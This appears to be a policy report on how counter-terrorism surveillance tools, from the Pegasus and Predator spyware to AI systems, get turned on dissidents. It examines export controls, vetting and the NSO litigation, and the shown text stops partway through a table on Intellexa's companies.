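# Preventing AI counter-terrorism tools from becoming instruments of domestic repression

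## How counter-terrorism tools are turned on dissidents, and the safeguards against it

A counter-terrorism tool is a technology that a security agency buys or uses for stated purposes that include preventing or investigating terrorism. Examples range from phone-hacking software to general-purpose AI models. Some governments have used such tools for domestic repression, meaning surveillance or force against people under their control because of those people's peaceful politics, journalism, religion or identity. An agency repurposes a tool when it uses the tool on targets or for purposes other than those the supplier sold it for or the authorities approved.

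Governments and companies have three main ways to prevent this. Governments can require permission for sales abroad. Suppliers can check their customers and turn away risky ones. After a sale, officials or the supplier can monitor how the customer uses the product. All three safeguards have been tried longest on commercial spyware, which private firms sell to governments for covertly taking data from phones and computers. That record is probably the best available evidence of how well they will work for AI.

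### What agencies buy

A terrorism inquiry often starts from a fragment, such as a phone number from a foreign intelligence service or a payment that looked odd to a bank. The tools help investigators get from the fragment to a person, and from that person to the rest of the group.

Interception equipment in a telephone or internet network copies traffic, or only its metadata (who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where). Metadata alone can show that two suspects share a contact nobody had noticed. Interception reveals less about what people wrote, because many messaging apps now encrypt text between phones. Spyware gets round this by taking messages from the phone itself, where they are readable.

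Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with stored photographs. Border police can use it to find a wanted man travelling on a false passport, and detectives can use it to trace a bomber's route through a station from camera footage. Data-fusion platforms bring together a person's records from separate databases, such as travel bookings, bank transfers, calls and vehicle registrations. *Safeguarding Against the Misuse and Abuse of Artificial Intelligence* (Pauwels, 2022) describes software that screens large volumes of financial transactions for signs of terrorist funding. Language models can translate, summarise and sort the contents of a seized laptop, which may hold more text in more languages than a team can read in time to prevent an attack.

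Critics of the trade in these tools mostly accept that there is a serious case for having them. Biometric Update's *UN cautions against biometrics in counterterrorism campaigns* reports that Britain's mission to the UN, replying to a critical report in 2023, said biometric information "helps us combat terrorism" but that its use must comply with human rights law. It is harder to establish how much the tools help, because agencies keep their successes and failures secret. The UN Human Rights Council's *Protecting Human Rights while Using Artificial Intelligence to Counter Terrorism* (2026), a briefing note for a meeting in Geneva, warns that many AI systems remain unproven in real conditions and that the companies behind them may overstate the benefits.

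### Four routes from terrorists to dissidents

*Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies* (Ní Aoláin, 2023) is the fullest general account of how counter-terrorism tools are repurposed. Ní Aoláin wrote it as UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, an independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints and whose reports bind no government. The report, which covers biometrics, drones, AI and spyware, argues that governments introduce intrusive technology by citing exceptional threats and promising strictly limited use, but that the limits rarely hold. It acknowledges that surveillance tools can disrupt terrorist violence and help bring perpetrators to justice, but points to revelations that governments have used them against politicians, journalists, lawyers and activists with no link to terrorism. Because the report surveys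 known abuses, it gives no rate of misuse and would include little about tools that stayed within their limits.

Ní Aoláin's explanation starts with the fact that states have never agreed on a legal definition of terrorism. Each writes its own, so a tool reserved for use against terrorists is only as restricted as that definition. If a statute covers any act that harms national unity, for example, police can use spyware on a newspaper columnist without breaking the law, and arguably without breaking the terms of sale. Tlhacoane (2026), writing in *Human Rights Council* for a human rights centre in Amman, reports that governments in the Arab region rely on anti-terrorism laws to jail opponents, journalists and human rights advocates.

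Ben Saul, who succeeded Ní Aoláin in November 2023, proposed a narrower model definition in early 2026. As Tlhacoane sets it out, a terrorist offence would need all of the following:

- a serious criminal act that intentionally causes death, serious bodily injury or hostage-taking
- a purpose of terrorising the public or a group, or of unduly compelling a government or international organisation
- a political or ideological aim, which must be a substantial one
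- serious damage to a country or an international organisation

The proposed definition of terrorism would exclude protest, dissent and strikes unless they intentionally caused death or serious injury, and damage to property unless it was a direct means of killing or injuring people, according to *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026), an account of the Council's debate. Several campaign groups told the Council that a better definition would not be enough, because governments use counter-terrorism powers to get round due process. They have a point, because a government that means to jail its critics can ignore a careful statute. But a narrow definition would at least make the misuse of a tool unlawful, which would give a court or an exporting government grounds to act. Such a definition is unlikely to be agreed soon. In *UN Special Rapporteur Ben Saul* (Baroni, 2026),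 Saul says not to expect any great breakthrough in the UN's talks on a terrorism convention, which have run for more than 25 years.

A government can also keep its definition of terrorism and change whom it lists as terrorists. Several governments in the Americas now list drug cartels and gangs as terrorist organisations. In the interview with Baroni, Saul said the consequences of such a listing range from frozen assets to American missile strikes on boats whose crews may have included fishermen. Those targets are not dissidents, but the powers apply to whoever is on the list. Facial recognition also depends on a list of people to look for. CIVICUS Lens' *Facial recognition* reports that Hungary's government under Viktor Orbán passed a law that in effect banned Pride events and let the authorities use facial recognition to identify participants. The law changed whose faces the police could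 look for without requiring any change to the technology.

If one state puts a journalist on its terrorist watchlist and shares the entry, border guards in other countries may stop that journalist in good faith. Just Security's *Will the Next U.N. Counterterrorism Strategy Hold States Accountable* points out that people can complain to an ombudsperson about the Security Council's Al-Qaeda sanctions list and to an independent commission about Interpol's files. Neither body covers watchlists that states share directly with each other.

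Emergency measures can also lead to repression more slowly, by becoming routine without anyone deciding that they should. In 2017 the Security Council, alarmed by foreign fighters travelling to and from Iraq and Syria, required every state to develop systems for collecting biometric data. Intelligence services had spoken of perhaps hundreds of fighters, but the mandate covers everyone who crosses a border, and Ní Aoláin found that the data are now also used to control migrants. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments used biometric capacity they had built for counter-terrorism to manage public health. Drones similarly moved from the battlefield to ordinary police work, and by 2023 more than 1,000 American police departments and at least 40 British forces used them. The worry is that police who already own drones for harmless uses, such as attending road accidents, can also fly them over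 demonstrations. Biometric Update's *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors* reports that non-binding UN guidance from 2024 says police must not use facial recognition to identify or track peaceful protesters.

Finally, a tool or its data can pass to another organization with a different job and different rules, such as an immigration service, a foreign partner or an enemy. Ní Aoláin notes that agencies lose control over the later use of whatever they share abroad. When foreign forces left Afghanistan in 2021, the Taliban gained access to extensive personal data through biometric devices that American troops had left behind.

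Azerbaijan is a more ambiguous case. A UN programme that helps states screen air passengers for terrorists gave the country legal advice and helped open its passenger-data centre in 2022. Amnesty International later reported that the government had imprisoned 300 political activists. Just Security says the UN's own software was not yet in use there and did not directly enable the arrests. The campaign group Statewatch claims that UN help lent the system legitimacy and contributed to infrastructure that powered the repression, which falls short of proof that officials searched the passenger records for a dissident's name.

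### The UN's later reports on AI

In a 2025 position paper on AI in counter-terrorism, Saul argues that earlier technologies brought waves of violations against journalists, activists and political opponents, and that "there is good reason to expect the same from AI" (quoted in Just Security). This is an argument from precedent, and the direct evidence is still thinner than it is for spyware. Harrison and Wisniak (2026) say that *Automating Repression Beyond Borders*, their study of how states pursue critics abroad, includes both documented and hypothetical cases. They also note that AI is not a core component of Pegasus, the best-known commercial spyware. In *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (2026), they describe an Egyptian system reported to scan Facebook, WhatsApp and other platforms for 26 categories of content, including calls for protest.

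Both rapporteurs object most strongly to exemptions. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI has a similar gap. Governments can answer that intelligence work needs secrecy and that the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. Saul told Baroni that the exemptions remove some of the most dangerous uses from effective regulation. He wants independent bodies with the power and expertise to inspect those uses, and human rights checks by developers and government users throughout a system's life. A report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, dated 18 June 2026, puts such checks at the centre of states' obligations on AI, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

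In July 2026 the UN General Assembly reviewed its global counter-terrorism strategy and, after months of deadlock, re-adopted the 2023 text without substantive change. The vote was 141 to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against. According to *A House Divided* (Saul, 2026), an American alternative draft had removed important references to privacy and surveillance while keeping, and in places expanding, the provisions on AI, biometrics and watchlists. That draft failed, as did every attempt to strengthen the safeguards.

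### Why a good detector mostly finds innocent people

Ní Aoláin argued that an AI assessment alone should never count as reasonable suspicion, because it is only a probability. A worked example shows how low that probability can be.

Take a country of 10 million people, 100 of whom are plotting an attack. A predictive surveillance system, which combines personal data to estimate who may become a threat, catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. These are generous figures. The system flags 90 plotters and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 people, which is about 10,000. The share of flagged people who are plotters is therefore

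90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) = 90 ÷ 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 112. The fault lies less with the software than with the rarity of plotters. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 111,000.

The system does cut the search from 10 million people to about 10,000, and investigators can then apply a second test. If that test were equally accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 81 plotters and about 10 innocent people would remain, which is an excellent result. But the mistakes are likely to be related, because both tests may draw on the same travel and contact records. A charity worker who often visits a conflict zone could be wrongly flagged by both for the same reason. A much larger share of the people flagged would be plotters if the agency started with a small group it already had grounds to suspect. The example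 therefore supports using such scores as leads within an inquiry, and counts against using them to search a whole population or to justify an arrest.

A system that identifies likely terrorist plotters typically learns from examples that people have labelled, and its calculations work the same way whoever is in those examples. If its operator replaces the files of convicted plotters with those of people who organised past demonstrations and retrains it, the same servers and phone records produce a list of likely protest organisers. Other tools can be redirected without retraining. The operator of a facial recognition system loads different photographs, the spyware operator enters a different number, and the user of a language model types a different instruction.

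The relabelled system may even work better. Suppose that 10,000 of the 10 million people organise protests and that the error rates stay the same. The system now flags 9,000 organisers and 9,990 others, so nearly half of its flags are correct, against fewer than one in a hundred before, because dissent is far more common than terrorism. False alarms also matter less to a repressive government. Harrison and Wisniak observe that merely knowing they can be identified keeps people away from protests. Questioning the wrong person therefore also helps to deter protest.

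### How the safeguards work

Suppose a company wants to sell phone spyware to another country's interior ministry. Different people can stop or limit the sale at different points.

The company can act first, and for longest, through human rights due diligence. The standard comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They give states a duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, and call for remedies for victims. To meet this responsibility through due diligence, a company assesses what harm its product and customers could do, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action worked, and reports publicly on what it did. For the spyware firm, this means examining the ministry's record and the country's terrorism law before signing, then building limits into the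 product and the contract. If abuse comes to light later, the firm should use whatever leverage it has over the ministry, and consider ending the relationship if that fails.

The firm that makes the judgement also earns money from the sale, and the Principles have no binding means of enforcement. Ní Aoláin proposed a treaty to address these weaknesses. Under it, a spyware company would have to prove that there was no tangible risk of abuse and could not rely on a customer's assurances alone, and likely victims could sue. Read strictly, that standard of proof might prevent most sales. She did not rule out a permanent ban, and called for a suspension of transfers in the meantime.

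Next comes the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named foreign destination or user. The process usually runs as follows:

1. Governments agree on a control list of sensitive items, many of them dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military or security uses. Spyware falls under the heading "intrusion software".
2. The company checks its product against the list and applies to its national licensing authority, naming the buyer and the intended use. It often attaches a signed statement from the buyer.
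3. Officials weigh the risks, typically with advice from the foreign and defence ministries.
4. They grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

The authority therefore has the most power just before delivery. Afterwards it can revoke the licence, which blocks further shipments and sometimes updates and technical support, but it cannot retrieve software already running on the ministry's servers. Officials also have wide discretion. Ní Aoláin points out that states designed this system for conventional arms, and that the discretion it leaves them lets companies shop around for a lenient jurisdiction.

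Control lists lag behind technology and may not include a general language model or a video-analysis program. A catch-all clause partly fills that gap by requiring exporters to get a licence before shipping an unlisted item if its intended use is of a prohibited kind. The EU has such a clause for cyber-surveillance items. These clauses typically apply once the authorities have warned the exporter about the intended use, or once the exporter knows of it. Unlike a control list, they therefore depend on what the authorities or the exporter know about the buyer's plans, and an exporter that asks the buyer few questions will know little about those plans.

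End-use monitoring means checking, after delivery, who uses the product, on whom and for what. Government officials can visit the buyer, as American export officers do for some shipments, and confirm that the equipment is at the location named in the licence. This works tolerably for a machine with a serial number, but an inspector can find a spyware server in the right building and still not know whose phones the ministry has entered. Only usage records can show that. A supplier that hosts the service may hold them, while one that installed its software on the customer's own computers may have no access to them. Ní Aoláin would therefore require all spyware to keep a permanent log that its user cannot edit, with a marker identifying the producer and the customer, so that a judge could reconstruct what happened. Intelligence agencies have reason to resist buying such a product, because a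 court could read the record of their targets.

The US government can also use the Entity List, on which the Commerce Department names foreign organisations that may not receive US-controlled items without a licence. A committee drawn from several departments decides which organisations to add, and officials often presume that licence applications for a listed organisation should be refused. The committee can act at any point in a tool's life, but usually does so after evidence of abuse has emerged. It can list either the abusive agency or the company that supplied it. A listed spyware maker may lose access to American components and software, but the listing does not disable tools it has already sold or in itself forbid anyone to buy from it.

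The export measures all apply only when something crosses a border, so a government that buys from its own firms needs no other state's permission. Foreign controls may still cover the parts those firms import, a question that arises with the police data platform in Xinjiang, but they do not cover the finished system or how the police use it. The remaining safeguards are the supplier's own conscience and domestic law (courts, data-protection rules and oversight of the security services). The legal safeguards work badly if they depend on complaints because, as Saul told Baroni, people often do not know they are under surveillance. Ní Aoláin therefore wants oversight bodies to have direct access to the agencies' operational systems, including the stored data and the records of who searched it.

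## Pegasus: export licences and customer vetting

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, sells Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone without its owner noticing. It sells only to governments and describes Pegasus as a tool against terrorism and serious crime. Before each sale, Israel's defence ministry must license the export and NSO reviews the customer's human rights record. Few surveillance products face this much scrutiny before delivery, yet for a decade researchers have kept finding Pegasus on the phones of journalists, opposition politicians and activists.

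### What the customer buys

An officer enters a phone number and, if the attack succeeds, can read what is on the phone. According to EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026), an account by the Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation, spyware of this kind can reach messages, contacts, photos and app data. It can also record the screen or turn on the microphone and camera. The attack often works without the owner tapping a link or doing anything else.

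A Pegasus customer can watch only a limited number of phones at once. An NSO executive testified in an American court in 2025 that the standard price for a European customer between 2018 and 2020 was about $7 million for 15 phones at a time, with an extra charge for phones abroad. At that price, an agency that uses Pegasus on a student organiser has presumably chosen that person over another target, so such cases are hard to explain as accidents of a wide search.

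### The two checks

Under a law of 2007, an Israeli defence exporter needs a marketing licence before it may promote a product to a foreign customer, and an export licence before it delivers. An agency of the defence ministry issues both and consults the foreign ministry. The buyer signs a declaration about how it will use the product. The ministry does not publish its decisions, so outsiders mostly learn of them from leaks and lawsuits. (Circles, a sister company of NSO, also held Bulgarian licences, which fall under the European Union's rules.)

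The licence requirement does stop some sales. The *New York Times* reported in 2022 that Israel had blocked Ukraine and Estonia from getting Pegasus, for fear of angering Russia. But *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that when NSO paused its Saudi contract after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Israeli officials pressed it to resume. NSO has denied that anyone used its technology against Khashoggi, though Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found signs of Pegasus on the phone of a Saudi dissident close to him. In these decisions, Israel plainly gave its foreign relations more weight than the risk of repression.

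NSO's own vetting took its present form in 2019, when the company adopted a human rights policy based on the UN Guiding Principles. Its first *Transparency and Responsibility Report*, from June 2021, describes the procedure. Staff score the customer's country on factors such as corruption, the rule of law and press freedom. Risky cases go to a committee of managers, who can refuse the sale or add conditions. The contract limits use to fighting terrorism and serious crime. If someone later alleges abuse, NSO can demand the customer's system logs and suspend the customer if it refuses. At the time, NSO reported 60 customers in 40 countries. It also said that it would not sell to 55 countries and that it had turned down more than $300 million in business on human rights grounds.

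Outsiders cannot verify those figures, because NSO does not name the customers it accepted or refused. In 2025, however, a lawyer for NSO told an American court that Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan were among the customers behind a wave of hacking in 2019. Those sales came before the 2019 policy, but NSO was already advertising an ethics committee, which would have found it hard to approve Uzbekistan if it had given much weight to press freedom.

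### The leaked list of 2021

In July 2021, 17 news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. Forbidden Stories, a journalism non-profit in Paris, coordinated it, and Amnesty International did the technical work. Reporters matched over 1,000 of the numbers to people in more than 50 countries, including at least 189 journalists, 85 human rights activists and over 600 politicians and officials. They concluded that NSO's customers had selected these people as possible targets.

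A number's presence on the list did not show that anyone had attacked the phone. To test the connection, Amnesty examined 67 phones whose numbers were listed. It found successful infections on 23 and attempted infections on another 14. Tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. For some phones, the time and date on the list came shortly before the first trace of Pegasus, sometimes only seconds before.

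The 37 hits in 67 phones are strong evidence that the list was connected to Pegasus, since chance would not produce that many. But the 55% rate cannot be used to estimate how many of the 50,000 were attacked, because the 67 were people whom reporters could identify and who agreed to hand over a phone. The organisers also never revealed where the list came from.

NSO denied that the 50,000 phone numbers were a list of Pegasus targets and suggested that they came from ordinary lookups on telephone networks. Shalev Hulio, then its chief executive, argued that 45 customers with about 100 targets a year each could not have reached 50,000 in the company's history. But in June 2022, NSO's general counsel told a European Parliament inquiry that its customers together had up to 12,000 or 13,000 targets a year, which would add up to 50,000 in about four years. The most likely explanation is that the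 list included both people whom customers attacked and people whom they only considered attacking.

### Evidence from individual phones

The firmest evidence of Pegasus infection comes from examining individual phones. Researchers copy a phone's logs and look for traces known from earlier Pegasus infections. A match shows that Pegasus was on the phone and roughly when, but it rarely shows who was operating it, as Starks (2026) notes in *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*. A phone without traces may still have been infected, because traces can be lost, and Android phones keep fewer useful records than iPhones do.

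Citizen Lab used such methods in 2016 to identify the first known target, Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates who remains in prison. Citizen Lab and Amnesty have since confirmed cases in many countries. These cases show that abuse happens but are weak evidence of how common it is, because the people who ask for a test are those who already suspect they are under surveillance.

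In 2019 WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, produced better evidence of how often the targets were improper. It found that NSO's software had attacked about 1,400 devices, which Access Now, a digital rights group, says belonged to people in 20 countries. WhatsApp detected the attack itself, so its count of devices does not depend on victims coming forward. In Space War's *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (2019), WhatsApp's head, Will Cathcart, puts the number of human rights defenders and journalists among the victims at more than 100, which is at least 7%. The true share of improper targets could be much higher, because that figure leaves out groups such as opposition politicians and lawyers, and nobody has published who most of the other victims were.

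### Serbia in 2026

Serbia's student movement grew out of protests over the collapse of a railway station canopy in Novi Sad, which killed at least 15 people in November 2024. In September 2026 the SHARE Foundation announced that at least 14 people had been targeted with spyware since the start of the year, including students, activists, a member of parliament and a local councillor. The evidence varies a good deal from person to person.

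| Number of people | Spyware | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pegasus | Forensic confirmation by Citizen Lab |
| 2 | New version of NoviSpy | Forensic analysis by SHARE, with review by Amnesty |
| 11 | Not yet known | Warning from Apple |

Apple sends these warnings when it is highly confident that an attacker has used commercial spyware against a customer, but it does not name the product, so only one of the 14 was a confirmed Pegasus case when SHARE published. A month later, Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported another, concluding with high confidence that Pegasus had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students. Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor, had also received a warning from Apple.

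NoviSpy, first discovered in Serbia in 2024, is a cruder program than Pegasus, and its developer is unknown. It gives access to much the same material, but installing it requires physical access to the phone. One of the two new victims was a student whose phone the police had taken during questioning. The other realised something was wrong when a pro-government television channel read out private messages live. SHARE and Amnesty suspect the Serbian police or secret service, and the circumstances support that suspicion.

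Nobody has shown who operated Pegasus in Serbia, but NSO sells only to states, and Serbia's government seems to have more interest in Belgrade students than any other. Serbia's intelligence agency dismissed the allegations as "trivial sensationalism" and accused the people making them of working for foreign intelligence services, according to Smalley (2026), in *Large group of Serbian opposition, activist figures targeted with spyware*.

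SHARE ties the attacks to the local elections of 29 March 2026. The student's confirmed infection fits reasonably well, because it ran from December 2025 into January 2026, while student protesters were organising for the vote. The link is weaker for the 11 people who received only a warning from Apple. Those warnings arrived in August, when the country was preparing for parliamentary elections expected in October, and they do not show when an attack took place.

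The NoviSpy cases also show why export controls on Pegasus would have a limited effect. Police who can detain a student for an afternoon can get much of the same data without Pegasus. Amnesty had earlier found that Serbian police used equipment from Cellebrite, another Israeli company, to break into detainees' phones before installing NoviSpy. Cellebrite then stopped supplying Serbia, but only after an outside group had published the evidence.

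### NSO's defence

NSO's main argument is that Pegasus saves lives. Hulio told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2019 that thousands of Europeans owed their lives to the company's staff. Some independent reporting supports the argument. The *New York Times Magazine* reported in 2022 that Mexican officials had used Pegasus in the hunt for the drug trafficker Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, and that European investigators had used it against terrorist plots and a child abuse ring. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, European police could no longer monitor a suspected Islamic State attacker's phone when WhatsApp warned the 1,400 targets in 2019. Nobody can check Hulio's number, but a tool this powerful has probably stopped some attacks. An agency that uses Pegasus against terrorists can still use it against journalists, however, so the argument supports having such a tool more than it supports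 the way NSO chooses its customers.

NSO also says that it cuts off customers who abuse its product. According to its 2021 report, it had cut off five since 2016, at a cost of more than $100 million in revenue. Its report on 2022 and 2023 listed six customers suspended or terminated, at a cost of $57 million, and its report on 2024 listed three investigations and one customer cut off. Documents from the WhatsApp lawsuit put the total at ten by late 2024, which roughly agrees with NSO's figures. The news site TechCrunch noted that NSO dropped these counts from its January 2026 report, while it was trying to enter the American market.

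In the best-documented case, such a cut-off depended on a tip, and the victims were prominent. In 2020 NSO learned that a customer had used Pegasus on Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and on her lawyers, during a custody case in London. NSO acted quickly, asking its adviser Cherie Blair to warn one of the lawyers, Fiona Shackleton, a member of the House of Lords. It later told the English High Court that it had ended the customer's contract. The court found in 2021 that agents of the ruler had carried out the hacking. Apple, WhatsApp or a forensic laboratory alerted most other known victims.

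NSO explains its dependence on tips by saying that customers run Pegasus themselves and that the company cannot see whom they target or what they collect. If that is right, practically only a complaint can start an investigation.

Evidence from Poland casts doubt on the claim. Poland bought Pegasus in 2017 under the Law and Justice party, and prosecutors say the country's anti-corruption bureau used it on 578 people up to 2022. Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026) reports that one of them was the head of the opposition's 2019 election campaign. Law and Justice says that the targets were legitimate suspects and that courts approved the surveillance. But a parliamentary commission found that the judges had not been told Pegasus could copy practically everything on a phone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Poland questions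 Israeli spyware security, expands cooperation with Turkey*.

In October 2026 prosecutors published what experts from Poland's internal security agency had found in the system itself. Smalley (2026), in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government*, gives the details:

- NSO had exclusive control of the server module that infected phones.
- The bureau lacked the passwords to many administrator accounts.
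- Collected data left Poland through foreign servers.
- NSO supplied updates and support over a remote connection, and during this work it had full access to the system while surveillance continued.

The prosecutors concluded that NSO had "technical access" to the collected material but could not say whether it had looked at any. Donald Tusk, the prime minister, goes further, saying NSO had full access to the information. Tusk led the opposition that Pegasus was used against, and his wife and daughter were among those caught up in the surveillance, so the prosecutors' narrower finding is safer to rely on. The former head of the bureau denies that Israeli authorities obtained Polish data. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab told Smalley that documents from the WhatsApp case support the Polish account.

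Intelligence agencies will not want a foreign company monitoring how they use Pegasus, so NSO has good commercial reasons to promise that it cannot. But a supplier with the access that the Polish experts describe could probably have built in an automatic check, such as an alert when a customer entered an elected politician's number. NSO did program Pegasus to refuse American numbers, so limits on who can be targeted are technically possible.

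### *WhatsApp v. NSO*

WhatsApp sued NSO in California in October 2019 over the attack on the 1,400 devices. NSO argued that it had acted for foreign governments and should share their immunity from lawsuits. American courts rejected that argument, and the case became the main source of sworn evidence about how the company works.

NSO maintained that customers alone operated Pegasus and collected the intelligence. WhatsApp's lawyers quoted NSO's own material to show that a customer needed only to enter a phone number and press "Install", after which NSO's system did the rest. Both descriptions can be true, because choosing a target, running the attack and reading the results are separate tasks. Israel, which licenses NSO, has made it harder to find out how customers use Pegasus. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that Israel's government had seized documents from NSO in 2020 to keep them out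 of the WhatsApp case. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) also cites a January 2026 report that Israel had blocked a Spanish judge's inquiry into Pegasus.

In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled, without a trial, that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. One basis was that an NSO server had sent messages through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019 (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). Because NSO's liability rested on its misuse of WhatsApp's computers, it would probably have lost even if all 1,400 targets had been terrorists. The ruling therefore protects a messaging platform and helps dissidents only indirectly.

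A jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages in May 2025. In October Hamilton found the punitive sum excessive, Kovacs (2025), in *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, reported, and limited it to nine times the compensation:

9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471

*Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports a final judgment of $4,447,190, including compensation. That is less than NSO's standard price for one European customer.

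The injunction Hamilton issued at the same time looked more serious. It permanently bars NSO from using or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp and from creating accounts there, and orders it to destroy code that depends on the service. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but so far it has not. The Serbian student's Pegasus infection began about two months after the order and came through Apple's iMessage, which the order does not cover.

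The injunction has also been hard to enforce on WhatsApp itself. In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging new attempts to lure users to malicious websites. Its evidence was a declaration by one of its investigators, who attributed 23 new accounts to NSO but did not disclose the markers behind the attribution. Hamilton did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction, but she refused Meta's request on 16 October because contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence" and the court could not check the attribution.

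Hamilton wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" in limiting the detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, replied that revealing detection methods would help NSO and every other attacker, and that demanding them would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Krapiva is right about the harm disclosure would do, and Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. But a judge can hardly punish a company on an accusation that only the accuser can test. Showing the court the markers under seal might have solved this, though NSO's lawyers would still have needed some chance to challenge them.

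NSO has appealed the liability ruling, the injunction and the damages to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In December 2025, Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal, finding that NSO had not strongly shown it was likely to win on liability, according to MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025). The Knight Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief in May 2026, and its case page, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), lists written arguments as still under way.

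### What the November 2021 measures changed

The US Commerce Department added NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware firm, to the Entity List in November 2021. It found that the companies had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it to target officials, journalists, activists and others.

Israel tightened its own rules within weeks. The business newspaper *Calcalist* reported that the defence ministry had cut the list of countries to which Israeli firms could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37, removing Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Morocco and Mexico. In December the ministry also revised the declaration that buyers sign, specifying that expressing an opinion or criticism did not count as terrorism. On paper, customers could no longer buy the tools for counter-terrorism and then apply their own definition of a terrorist.

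NSO's finances got much worse. Its management and a private equity fund had bought it in 2019 at a valuation of about $1 billion. Three weeks after the listing, the credit agency Moody's cut NSO's rating and warned of a growing risk that it would default on some $500 million of debt. The incoming chief executive resigned. By 2022 the firm managing the fund's stake regarded it as worthless to investors, and the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks about buying NSO's technology after the White House objected. NSO had roughly 700 employees that year and fewer than 400 by 2025. Its chief executive testified at the WhatsApp trial that it had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, although a company facing punitive damages has a strong incentive to present its finances as weak.

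It is hard to say how much of this the Entity List caused. The Pegasus Project had appeared four months earlier, Apple sued NSO the same month, and Israel cut NSO off from several of its most valuable markets at about the same time. The listing probably did the most damage by deterring lenders and buyers, who did not want ties to a company the US government had singled out.

The effect on customers was smaller. NSO's later reports describe about 55 customers in 31 countries, down from 60 in 40. The reduction presumably took Pegasus away from some of the worst abusers, but India and Spain were among the 37 countries that *Calcalist* named. In 2022 Citizen Lab reported the use of Pegasus against more than 60 people connected with the Catalan independence movement, and Spain's intelligence chief acknowledged surveillance of 18 of them with court approval. In 2023 Amnesty found that two Indian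 journalists had been targeted with Pegasus. A country list permits sales to any agency in an approved country, however that agency uses the product.

Serbia was not among the 37, but Pegasus was in use there at the end of 2025. Israel may have changed the list since, made an exception for Serbia, or left an old licence in force. The operator may also have been another country's agency. Because of the ministry's secrecy, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right, or whether the Serbian cases are a failure of the rules or an authorised sale.

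NSO's lenders took over the company after it ran into debt trouble, and one of its founders, Omri Lavie, regained control in 2023. In October 2025 NSO confirmed that American investors had bought a controlling stake for tens of millions of dollars. *Calcalist* reported that the film producer Robert Simonds led them. David Friedman, who was ambassador to Israel in Donald Trump's first term, became executive chairman the next month. The Entity List restricts what American firms may supply to NSO, but it did not prevent the investors from buying the company. NSO's headquarters remain in Israel, and its exports still need Israeli licences.

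NSO also remains on the Entity List, as far as public reports show. The *Washington Post* reported in May 2025 that officials had rebuffed an attempt to remove it, and The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described it as blacklisted in June 2026. The company has kept lobbying in Washington under its new owners. Removal would restore its access to American suppliers, although separate rules govern whether federal agencies may buy its spyware.

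## Predator: a seller spread across several countries

NSO exports Pegasus from Israel, so Israel's defence ministry can refuse any sale. Tal Dilian, a former commander of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, built a rival business that no single government oversaw. Since 2019 his group, Intellexa, has sold spyware called Predator through companies in several countries. Predator gives its operator much the same access to a phone as Pegasus, though the phone's owner usually has to open a link first. Intellexa officially markets it for counter-terrorism and police work. *Intellexa's Global Corporate Web* (Vögele, 2025), a study for the American security company Recorded Future, describes a consistent pattern of use against journalists, activists and politicians.

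### A group in pieces

The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Members of the Intellexa Commercial Spyware Consortium* (2024) describes Intellexa as a marketing label for a group of companies that Dilian wholly or partly controlled, and identifies the first five companies below. The sixth comes from *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions*, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ).

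| Company | Country | Role | First US measure |
|---|---|---|---|
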